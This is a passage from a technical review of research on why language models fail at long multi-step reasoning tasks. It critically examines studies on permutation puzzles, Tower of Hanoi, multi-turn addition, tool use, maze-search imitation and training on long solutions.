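The evidence for this formula also weakened between versions. The first version listed $\epsilon_0 + \gamma d$ and $\epsilon_0 + \gamma d/L_{\text{eff}}$ as separate models and gave the second a better score, although they are the same straight line. The later version merges them, and a curve with one more parameter now fits better than the line.

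Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which success falls to 50%. It is about 22 swaps for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 for the main group of models. Success declines smoothly with depth, so the horizon is not a sharp boundary, and its value depends on the success rate one chooses. For a 95% chance of success, the same formula gives a horizon of 2.4 swaps.

### Encouraging longer reasoning

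On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, free reasoning solved 17% to 42%, depending on the model, and the exact solver raised this to between 76% and 94%. Encouragement added only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Free reasoning | Gain from encouragement | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 0.8 pp | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 0.8 pp | 93.6% |
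| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 0.7 pp | 93.1% |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 1.0 pp | 94.2% |

The solver result is useful for anyone who needs correct answers, but it is weak evidence about why the models fail without a solver. A program can sort a row of numbers exactly, so we should expect a large gain whatever caused the errors.

If the models failed because they preferred short reasoning, encouragement should have helped, provided it made them reason longer. It is unclear whether it did, because Guo and colleagues give token counts only for free reasoning and for the solver. The encouragement may also have added little, since the free-reasoning prompt already included instructions to give every swap and every arrangement.

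The statistics are weak too. Guo and colleagues ran each condition three times with the model always outputting the most probable token, so the runs differed only through small technical variations. They did not pair results for the same puzzle across conditions, which would have made the comparison much more sensitive. Their equivalence test also checked only whether the difference was below five points. As they acknowledge, the results could pass this test even with a preference effect of about that size.

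Giving the correct depth helped more, by an average of 5.7 points. This hint doesn't increase the network's attention bandwidth, so some of the failures must have another cause, or at least another remedy. A model given the depth can use it to detect that it has stopped too early, or that a much longer solution probably contains a mistake. In a sample of 2,847 failed traces across all tasks, the model declared success before reaching the target in 21% and looped in 11%. It may have lost track of the state first in some of these traces and simply stopped checking the state against the target in others.

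### Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions

Guo and colleagues consider fine-tuning their sharpest test. If a preference for short reasoning caused the failures, training on complete solutions should remove that preference, but a limit built into the network should remain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B three times through a set of 5,000 worked solutions. On puzzles with more than 20 swaps, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

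Most of the improvement was on shallow puzzles. The last column of the following table gives the expected accuracy if training had halved the error rate at every step. Since all steps have to succeed, halving a small per-step error rate turns an overall success rate of *p* into roughly √*p*.

| Depth | Before training | After training | If every step's error rate had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 93% |
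| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 78% |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 53% |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 41% |
| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 25% |

Training almost exactly halved the error rate on puzzles of up to ten swaps, but this improvement did not carry over to longer puzzles. This is the study's best evidence that long solutions are harder for some reason besides the accumulation of ordinary mistakes.

That difficulty could come from attention, but the deeper puzzles also have more items, and 5,000 examples may be too few to teach a model to copy long rows accurately. Huang and colleagues found that training on permutations often leaves attention diffuse until the model practises on longer problems. Training one small model once on 5,000 examples is not enough to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of data, a limitation Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the first version.

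That version nevertheless presented the ceiling as a theorem. Under the theorem, no training data could raise accuracy at a depth *d* beyond the horizon $d^*$ by more than an amount proportional to $d^*/d$. The later version presents the ceiling as a curve fitted to the results, and Guo and colleagues label it "empirical" in their conference slides. The argument for the ceiling assumes much of what the experiment was supposed to establish, namely that training can lower $\epsilon_0$ but cannot slow the rise in the error rate.

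Even with that assumption, the error formula allows large gains. If training halved GPT-4o's $\epsilon_0$ from 0.02 to 0.01 and left the rise unchanged, success at 30 steps would increase from 34% to 47%, and the horizon from 22 to about 28. Under the formula, training could therefore succeed, but it would have to reduce the starting error rate considerably.

The reported results also changed. The first version of *The Deterministic Horizon* gave a gain of 3.2 points and listed fine-tuning scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although its text described fine-tuning only for Llama. The later version gives a fine-tuning result on this puzzle only for Llama. The conference's plain-language summary still states that harder training does not repair the collapse, without mentioning that the puzzle's only fine-tuning result is for Llama.

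The slides no longer include two other arguments from the first version among the discriminating tests. One was that different models tended to fail on the same puzzles, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. A shared architecture could explain this, but so could differences in puzzle difficulty, since a row of 16 items is harder than a row of 8 for any model. The other was that T5-Large, an older and smaller model whose encoder attends to the input in both directions, solved 67% of puzzles at depth 30, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues had trained T5-Large on the task but only prompted GPT-4o, so the gap could show how much training helps, which would count against their conclusion.

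### Overlap between claimed and true arrangements

To examine the errors more directly, Guo and colleagues compared the arrangements the model claimed to have reached with the true arrangements, those its own swaps would produce. They call the overlap the State-Space Jaccard, after a standard measure that divides the number of elements two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also calculated precision, the share of claimed arrangements that are true, and recall, the share of true arrangements that the model claimed.

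The first version used this to decide between the two explanations. If a model could track the state but preferred to write less, it should leave out true arrangements but make few false claims, so recall would fall while precision stayed high. If it could not track the state, both should fall. Between depth 10 and depth 50, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.11 and recall from 0.81 to 0.07.

Guo and colleagues no longer think that the measure can distinguish between possible causes of the mistakes. Each line of a trace adds one arrangement to each set, so the two sets stay about the same size. If a trace has 20 lines and 12 of the claimed arrangements are true, precision and recall are both about 12/20, whatever caused the mistakes. Precision was also slightly higher than recall at every depth, which is the opposite of what their argument needed.

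The overlap shows that models drift from the true state, but it gives little evidence of how tracking fails. After one mistake, a model can apply every later swap correctly and still never return to the true state. In the traces analysed, 91% of the steps that followed a faulty step contained no new errors. A low overlap at depth 50 may therefore reflect one or two early mistakes more than a general loss of the ability to apply a swap.

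Models such as o3-mini reason in hidden text, so their visible lines may also be a write-up of that reasoning. A mistake in those lines could have come from the hidden reasoning or from copying out its result.

### Evidence that attention causes the errors

The theoretical part of the study puts an upper limit on the number of states that a transformer can tell apart at one step. With *H* heads, value vectors of length $d_h$ and a context of *N* tokens, the limit for one layer is, apart from a constant,

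$$\log_2 |S| \le H\,\log_2(N)\,\sqrt{d_h}$$

The factor $\log_2 N$ is the number of bits needed to pick out one of *N* positions. The factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ is meant to represent how many distinct directions a value vector can reliably carry, which Guo and colleagues state is a modelling assumption. The first version had $\log_2(N/H)$, as if each head read only a share of the text, although in an ordinary transformer each head can read all of it.

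The theorem's limit is far above what the puzzles require. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with vectors of length 128 and a context window of 128,000 tokens, which gives a limit of about 6,000 bits per layer. An arrangement of 16 items takes 44 bits. Guo and colleagues accept in the slides that total capacity is not the limiting factor, and say instead that the bits required at each step do not fit. But each step requires only those 44 bits, less than a hundredth of the limit. The model also writes each new arrangement one item at a time, and choosing one of 16 items takes only four bits. If attention is the bottleneck, it must deliver much less than the theorem allows, as Schnabel and colleagues also had to assume when they proposed a low effective bandwidth.

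Measurements of attention entropy provide more direct evidence. Across five open models, accuracy was lower when entropy was higher, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But entropy and the chance of an error both rise as the text gets longer, so entropy and accuracy would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The size of the rise in entropy is more informative than the correlation. In Llama-3.3-70B, average entropy was 4.21 bits and rose by 0.023 bits per reasoning step, or about half a percent. In the fitted formula, the error rate rises by 0.1 points per step from a base of 2 points, or 5% of the base. Guo and colleagues calculate that the measured growth in entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires.

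This leaves attention dilution with a small role. Even if GPT-4o's error rate stayed constant at 2% per step, half of its 35-step solutions would fail, giving a horizon of about 35 swaps. The rise in error rate that entropy accounts for would shorten the horizon to about 32, while the full fitted rise shortens it to 22. Most of the drop from 35 to 22 must therefore come from something else.

Guo and colleagues also looked for an effect of architecture by comparing models of different sizes. The horizon was close to $0.314\sqrt{d_h H}$ in four open models:

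| Model | Heads | Observed horizon | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 28 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64 | 28 | 28.4 |

The close fit rests on a comparison between two small models and two large ones, with a constant chosen to match all four. The vectors have length 128 in every model, so the data provide no evidence about the effect of $d_h$. The larger models also have more parameters, and Guo and colleagues report that a law based on parameter count fits equally well. Depth is another possible explanation, since Llama's larger version has 80 layers and the smaller one 32. We would expect a longer horizon in the larger models on either architectural account, or if larger models simply learn the task better.

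In another test, cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 only moved the horizon from 28 to 27. This confirms that the size of the window is not the problem. It does not test attention within the window, because the model's traces averaged about 1,400 tokens and almost all would still have fitted in the smaller window.

### Failure at depth and the choice of length

The two explanations in this study are narrower than the attention-limit and allocation accounts. The first, that the model "cannot track the state," is about whether a long solution succeeds, whereas the attention-limit account is about why the solution is long. To support that account, an experiment would have to show that a model writes more steps because attention can't deliver enough information for it to use fewer. Here, the puzzle and the required format largely determined the number of lines.

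For the same reason, the experiment cannot support the slides' claim that long reasoning causes the failure. The accuracy curve compares puzzles of different depths, and a deep puzzle has no short solution. Separating the length of the reasoning from the length of the problem would require testing the same puzzle with different numbers of swaps per line, as Wu and colleagues did with additions.

"Prefers short reasoning" also poorly describes what Wu and colleagues found, since reward training moved their model toward the length at which it was most accurate. A model already near that length should gain little from a request to write more, so the weak effect of encouragement is compatible with their account. In the later version, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions they tested for the rival view were their own extrapolations. The prediction for fine-tuning also changed, from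 a recovery of more than 30% in the first version to one of 5 points or more in the slides.

The allocation account is harder still to test with these data, because none of the five conditions varied the token price or the reward for a correct answer. If extra reasoning doesn't help on deep puzzles, a model that allocated its effort well would gain nothing by responding to encouragement. The one large change in length came from the solver, which reduced GPT-4o's average output from about 1,850 tokens to about 310. All the accounts predict this reduction, because the solver replaces reasoning that the model would otherwise have to write out.

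The puzzles establish that several models from 2024 and 2025 made mistakes in roughly one step out of thirty, and that a modest amount of training did not fix this in one small model on long problems. In the slides, Guo and colleagues say they would change their view if a model reached 76% to 94% beyond the horizon without a tool. The newest model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, so later models' performance on long execution tasks is directly relevant to that condition.

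## Tower of Hanoi and long execution tasks: when reasoning shortens or breaks down

The permutation puzzles largely fixed how many lines a model had to write, so they could not show how reasoning length changes when a model begins to fail. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that on other puzzles, reasoning models write more as the puzzle gets harder, but write less near the point where they stop solving it, even though they have tokens left.

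### Four puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty depends on a single number *N*:

- In Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks of different sizes form a stack on one of three pegs. The model has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves.
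- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row have to swap sides, which takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges *N* blocks from two stacks into a given order on one. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

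"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

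On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. The number of reasoning tokens rose with difficulty, then declined near the size where accuracy collapsed. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) had already described a similar peak for o3-mini, at a problem size of about 100, and suggested a "frustration" effect.

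Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This is less surprising because the Hanoi algorithm is so well known that the models had probably learned it already, and the Checker Jumping algorithm was a trial-and-error search, which left the models to work out most of the solution themselves.

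### Output limits and accumulating mistakes

Critics replied that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that a Hanoi answer must list every move, at about ten tokens each. The table's last column shows how often a model would succeed if it got 0.67% of its moves wrong, a rate chosen to match DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% accuracy with eight disks.

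| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success with 0.67% mistakes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

A list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so we can't learn anything about reasoning from failures at that size. Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up only a few percent of the token budget.

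Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and argues that they chose to stop. His evidence is an output posted online in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically after about 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten disks, whereas a model that merely stopped would leave an incomplete list of correct moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can produce the algorithm, but writing a familiar program doesn't test whether they can carry out thousands of moves.

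Accumulating mistakes explain more of the collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete all 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. The same model would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time. With DeepSeek-R1's apparent error rate of 0.67% per move, however, accuracy falls from 43% to 18% to 3% as the puzzle grows from seven to nine disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks.

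Shojaee and colleagues answer that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always chose the most probable token, so random sampling is not to blame. This doesn't refute the argument that errors accumulate, because a model's most probable move can also be wrong. A better objection is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come no earlier in the larger puzzle.

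River Crossing had a different flaw, which was that the original study counted failures on puzzles that have no solution. The boat held three people in the larger puzzles, too few to solve them with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, and note that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Accumulated errors can't easily explain that, because a model would have to get about one move in four wrong to succeed only 5% of the time on 11 moves.

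In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled most with four or five pairs when the boat held three. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings that all follow the same pattern. Long answers evidently don't give the model much trouble when it has little to search for or keep track of.

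Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the output limit explains the failures on Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time and giving the model the current position with each request. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, and its token use per request also fell. An output limit can't explain that fall, because each answer needed only a few moves.

### Why a model might stop early

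Neither the attention-limit account nor the depth-limit account predicts that reasoning will get shorter on larger puzzles. If a model lacks the attention bandwidth or the depth to solve a puzzle in a few steps, a larger puzzle should take more steps, and the reasoning should grow until the model runs out of tokens.

Limited attention could still end the reasoning early if the model loses track of the puzzle and wrongly reports that it is solved. Guo and colleagues found such premature claims of success in about a fifth of their failed traces. The model could lose track even though an eight-disk Hanoi puzzle has only 6,561 possible arrangements, which 13 bits can encode, because the required list gives moves rather than arrangements. Unless the model also writes down where the disks are, it has to find each disk's latest move among many similar entries, where attention dilution is a particular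 risk.

On the allocation account, the model cuts its reasoning short because continuing would gain almost nothing on a puzzle it has little chance of solving. This account fits the finding that reasoning length fell near the point where accuracy collapsed in most of the experiments, even though the puzzles differ greatly in their number of moves.

Confirming it, however, would require showing that the model estimates its chances of success and that this estimate affects how long it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues measured no such estimate. The model's remark in Lawsen's example is about the length of the answer, not the chance of success, and a model's stated reason may not be the real one. Khan and colleagues did see o4-mini label solvable river-crossing puzzles "logically impossible", but only after a great deal of reasoning, so this judgement saved few tokens.

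Other behavior looks like poor allocation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went over its three-move solution to a two-disk puzzle six more times before answering. On large puzzles, it often settled early on a wrong solution and used the rest of its reasoning on it. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi in turns, the pair moved disks back and forth without progress while token use stayed high, so failure alone does not make a model stop.

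According to the training-habit account, reasoning shortens or breaks down when a puzzle requires lengths that the model never saw in training. If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, and nearly every attempt at a ten-disk puzzle fails, training will rarely reinforce the long reasoning the puzzle requires. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data.

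This account is easy to test if models simply avoid unfamiliar lengths, because their reasoning should then peak at about the same number of tokens in every puzzle. If the habit is tied to familiar puzzle sizes instead, it is harder to distinguish from giving up, because accuracy and length would both fall once the puzzle became unfamiliar.

Reasoning length could also fall because the models change their method. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles, models tend to skip the moves in their reasoning and go straight to the final list. Shojaee and colleagues counted reasoning tokens separately from the answer, so the reasoning would get shorter even if the total output did not. This might also be why Claude made mistakes earlier with twelve disks than with ten, since it would have worked out less in advance.

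### Hard problems and newer models

Evidence from models released in 2026 comes from mathematics and logic rather than these puzzles. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports token counts at four levels of difficulty. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 79,100 to 54,800 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens, which the study interprets as giving up on lines of reasoning sooner.

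Part of this fall comes from counting only failed attempts, which leaves out the shorter successful ones at the easiest level and so raises the average there. Over all attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell only from 62,800 to 54,800 tokens, with most of the drop at the last level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average still fell steadily, from 26,800 to 19,900. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more at the hardest level than at the easiest, so the pattern depends on the model.

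When Claude Opus 4.6 translated items from a logic textbook into formal language, its failed attempts used a median of four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its successful ones, according to *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026). Yet the same model wrote less on harder mathematics. Both results would make sense if the logic items still looked solvable to the model and the hardest mathematics did not, but neither study measured the model's estimate of its chances of success.

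### Carrying out a plan over many turns

The puzzles require a model to both search for a solution and execute it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the search by putting the plan and the necessary knowledge in the prompt. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total.

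Without reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly when tested on each task separately, so the errors came from combining the two while keeping a running total.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. So the model was making new mistakes more often. This could be because the context gets longer, because it fills up with the model's own wrong answers, or both.

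Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls over a long task because the context grows or because it contains the model's earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones in the same format that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, any loss since the first turn had to come from the longer context. Smaller models lost accuracy this way, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

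The permutation puzzles show a similar pattern, with new errors about three times as common after a faulty step as after a correct one. Some of that difference may come from harder puzzles, which produce more errors of both kinds. But part of the deterioration in long solutions could come from earlier errors in the context rather than from the number of tokens.

When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Their context also no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, and the traces that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its earlier totals has to add up the old values again, so avoiding earlier errors this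 way may make reasoning longer.

Deleting old turns also helped, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Asking models to check their earlier work helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon used up their context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself.

### Thousands of steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of words that models could add up with at least 80% accuracy when given all the words at once. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, could handle no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

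As with parity, a transformer of fixed depth could in theory do this in one pass, but these models had not learned to. Architecture may also matter. Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with another mechanism for long texts, did better than some larger models that use only ordinary attention, though the models also differ in their training.

If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with roughly one in thirty in the permutation puzzles. This doesn't meet the condition Guo and colleagues set for changing their minds, because addition is a different task. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a model can add them in groups, whereas swaps have to stay in order. The result still shows that a reasoning model from 2025 could carry out thousands of simple steps reliably, which would be impossible if its attention deteriorated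 on every task as quickly as the curve fitted to the permutation puzzles suggests.

### Leaving the execution to a program

Khan and colleagues attribute the puzzle failures to a lack of tools. With access to Python, o4-mini tested its first plan for a river crossing with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, found a mistake and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a faulty plan without noticing the problem. These are single demonstrations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved much larger crossings of this kind without tools. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a correct answer from a program is little evidence of reasoning, much as using a calculator defeats the purpose of a mathematics exam.

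*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) studies tools in a more controlled task. The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula term by term. Each term contains a few on/off variables and equals 1 if all of them are on. The model receives the terms found so far and a set of examples, each showing which variables are on, which terms count, and whether an odd number of the counted terms equal 1.

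Suppose two of the earlier terms count in one example and both equal 1. They cancel out, so if the example is labelled "odd", the new term must equal 1 and all its variables must be on. By combining several examples, the model can work out which variables the new term contains. If the term contains three of the twelve variables, there are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

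Galanti (2026) reports in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* that, without tools, the accuracy of small Qwen3 models fell towards chance as the number of earlier terms grew. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, stayed accurate with more terms but also declined, though each answered only a handful of questions per setting. When the small models could write, run and correct code in up to ten rounds, they remained accurate with as many as 127 earlier terms.

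The earlier terms were always correct, so conditioning on the model's own past answers cannot explain the decline. Koplow and colleagues attribute the decline to limited depth. But more terms also give the model more information to process in every example, so the task doesn't separate limited depth from limited attention.

A large gain from code would be expected on either account, as with the exact solver in the permutation puzzles. The failure of a 4-billion-parameter model is more informative. Even with code, which it had one attempt at and could not revise, it failed when there were many earlier terms. It therefore had trouble getting the procedure right as well as carrying it out.

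## Mazes and reinforcement learning: reasoning length as a product of training

The training-habit account attributes reasoning length to the training data or objective. Researchers can test the influence of the data by training a network from scratch on texts of known length, and that of the objective by changing it while keeping the network the same.

### Learning to imitate a maze search

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example gave a maze, a written record of a search by the A* algorithm, and the resulting path. A* is a standard method for finding shortest paths. It keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and for each cell *n* it calculates

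$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* explores the listed cell with the smallest *f*, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

In one example, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12), four moves away with no walls between them. The neighbouring cell (17, 11) is one step from the start and three from the goal, so its *f* is 1 + 3 = 4. On the other side of the start, (19, 11) has an *f* of 1 + 5 = 6, and A* never explores it. The written record has an entry for each cell that A* adds or explores, so its length, 25 entries, measures exactly how much work the algorithm did.

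The model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two open cells. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same type.

Palod and colleagues then gave the model 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal. It solved only five, and it often wrote far more than A* would have. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit without ever giving a path.

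Those texts were longer than even a full search would be. A* normally adds each cell once and explores it once, at most, and each entry takes five tokens, so searching all 900 cells would take about 9,000 tokens. The model must have repeated itself or written invalid entries. An empty grid is easy for a person to solve, but it looks nothing like the narrow corridors in the training data.

### Where length follows the amount of work

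*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by some of the same researchers, gives correlations between the length of the model's trace and the length of the true A* record. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings.

| Test mazes | Number | Solved | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
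| Wilson, as in training | 1,000 | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style, with loops | 1,000 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five types together | 5,000 | 43.4% | 0.008 | 0.41 |

On familiar mazes, the length of the model's reasoning ranked the problems almost perfectly. The Pearson correlation was lower, probably because of a few extremely long outputs, which affect a linear correlation much more than a ranking. On Searchformer-style mazes, which place walls at random, the relationship disappeared.

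Training did not reward the model for saving tokens or for judging whether more search was worthwhile. Yet its rank correlation of 0.98 is higher than most reported correlations between reasoning length and human response times. Imitation alone can therefore produce a close match between length and difficulty.

Palod and colleagues attribute the match to "approximate recall" of the training data, which understates what the model learned. The model had never seen the test mazes, yet in 97.7% of those it solved, its written search followed the rules of A* without a mistake. It had apparently learned a search procedure that worked on one type of maze, and the length of the written search depended on how soon the procedure reached the goal.

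The lack of correlation on Searchformer-style mazes is also less informative than it seems, because the model solved none of them. A fairer test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can still solve. It solved 83% of mazes generated with Kruskal's algorithm and 54% of those from another generator, but neither study reports separate correlations for these mazes.

In a further experiment, a model's success depended closely on the lengths it had seen in training. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the model on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new problems in that range, 35.0% of those requiring 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those requiring 4,000 to 4,500.

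Accumulating mistakes would have caused a smaller drop. If the familiar problems averaged 2,250 tokens and each token carried the same risk of a mistake, the model should still have solved about 48% at 4,250 tokens. Attention dilution is also an unlikely cause, since 4,250 tokens is only about a fifth longer than the longest training records. This supports the earlier suggestion that reasoning can break down at lengths missing from the training data.

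### Searches copied from the wrong maze

In another version of the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each maze the search record of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. The record's length was therefore unrelated to the maze it was paired with. They compared training on this data with training on correct records and on paths alone.

The small model solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes when trained on the swapped records, 79.9% when trained on the correct ones and 10.0% when trained on paths alone. Writing out a search evidently helped even when the search was of a different maze. The extra tokens may have let the network do computation that doesn't appear in the text, as the depth-limit account would allow, or the records may have made the task easier to learn. Either way, a trace can be useful even when its length is unrelated to the problem.

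The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples:

| Training examples for Qwen3-8B | Wilson mazes solved | Depth-first mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct search, then path | 100% | 99.3% |
| Search of another maze, then path | 98.0% | 76.6% |

On Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B needed to write almost nothing before its answer. The version trained on correct searches therefore wrote them out because its training examples did, not because limited attention bandwidth or depth forced it to. On depth-first mazes, which have longer corridors, a correct search raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and an irrelevant one didn't help. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered for this model, although the smaller model's results had suggested otherwise. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that Qwen3-8B's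 original training may already have included practice on mazes.

### Long examples without hard problems

Large language models also imitate the length of the examples they are trained on. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) removed the less important tokens from worked solutions and trained smaller models on what remained. A model trained on full solutions to school mathematics problems wrote 189 tokens on average. Models trained on 90%, 80% and 70% of each solution averaged 161, 148 and 134 tokens, nearly in proportion to the amount kept.

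Developers usually obtain long training examples by choosing hard problems, so it is unclear whether models benefit from the difficulty or the length. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, separated the two by joining easy problems in pairs. In one example, the model must work out how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and then how many hot dogs are left over after packing them in fours. They compared training on these pairs with training on single hard problems whose solutions were about as long.

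On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.3% whether it was trained on easy or hard examples. In a similar comparison with composite problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on the easy ones and 10% after training on the hard ones, a difference of one question out of AIME's 30. Neither result suggests that hard examples are better, but the tests are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

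Shen and colleagues then varied only the length. They sorted problems of equal difficulty by the length of their solutions and trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 300 examples at a time. These are the results for the shortest and longest solutions on MATH-500:

| Length of training solutions | Accuracy | Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | 87.6% | 2,148 | 8,247 |
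| 12,000 tokens | Almost 93% | 4,716 | 15,695 |

The architecture and test questions were the same, so the change in training made the model write about twice as much. However, the training solutions were eight times as long, so the model did not simply copy their length. It still wrote much more when it was wrong.

Accuracy also rose, so the longer text was not just padding. Some of the gain may come from the amount of training, since 300 long solutions contain eight times as many tokens as 300 short ones. Training on equal numbers of tokens would show how much of the benefit comes from length itself.

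### How GRPO favors long wrong answers

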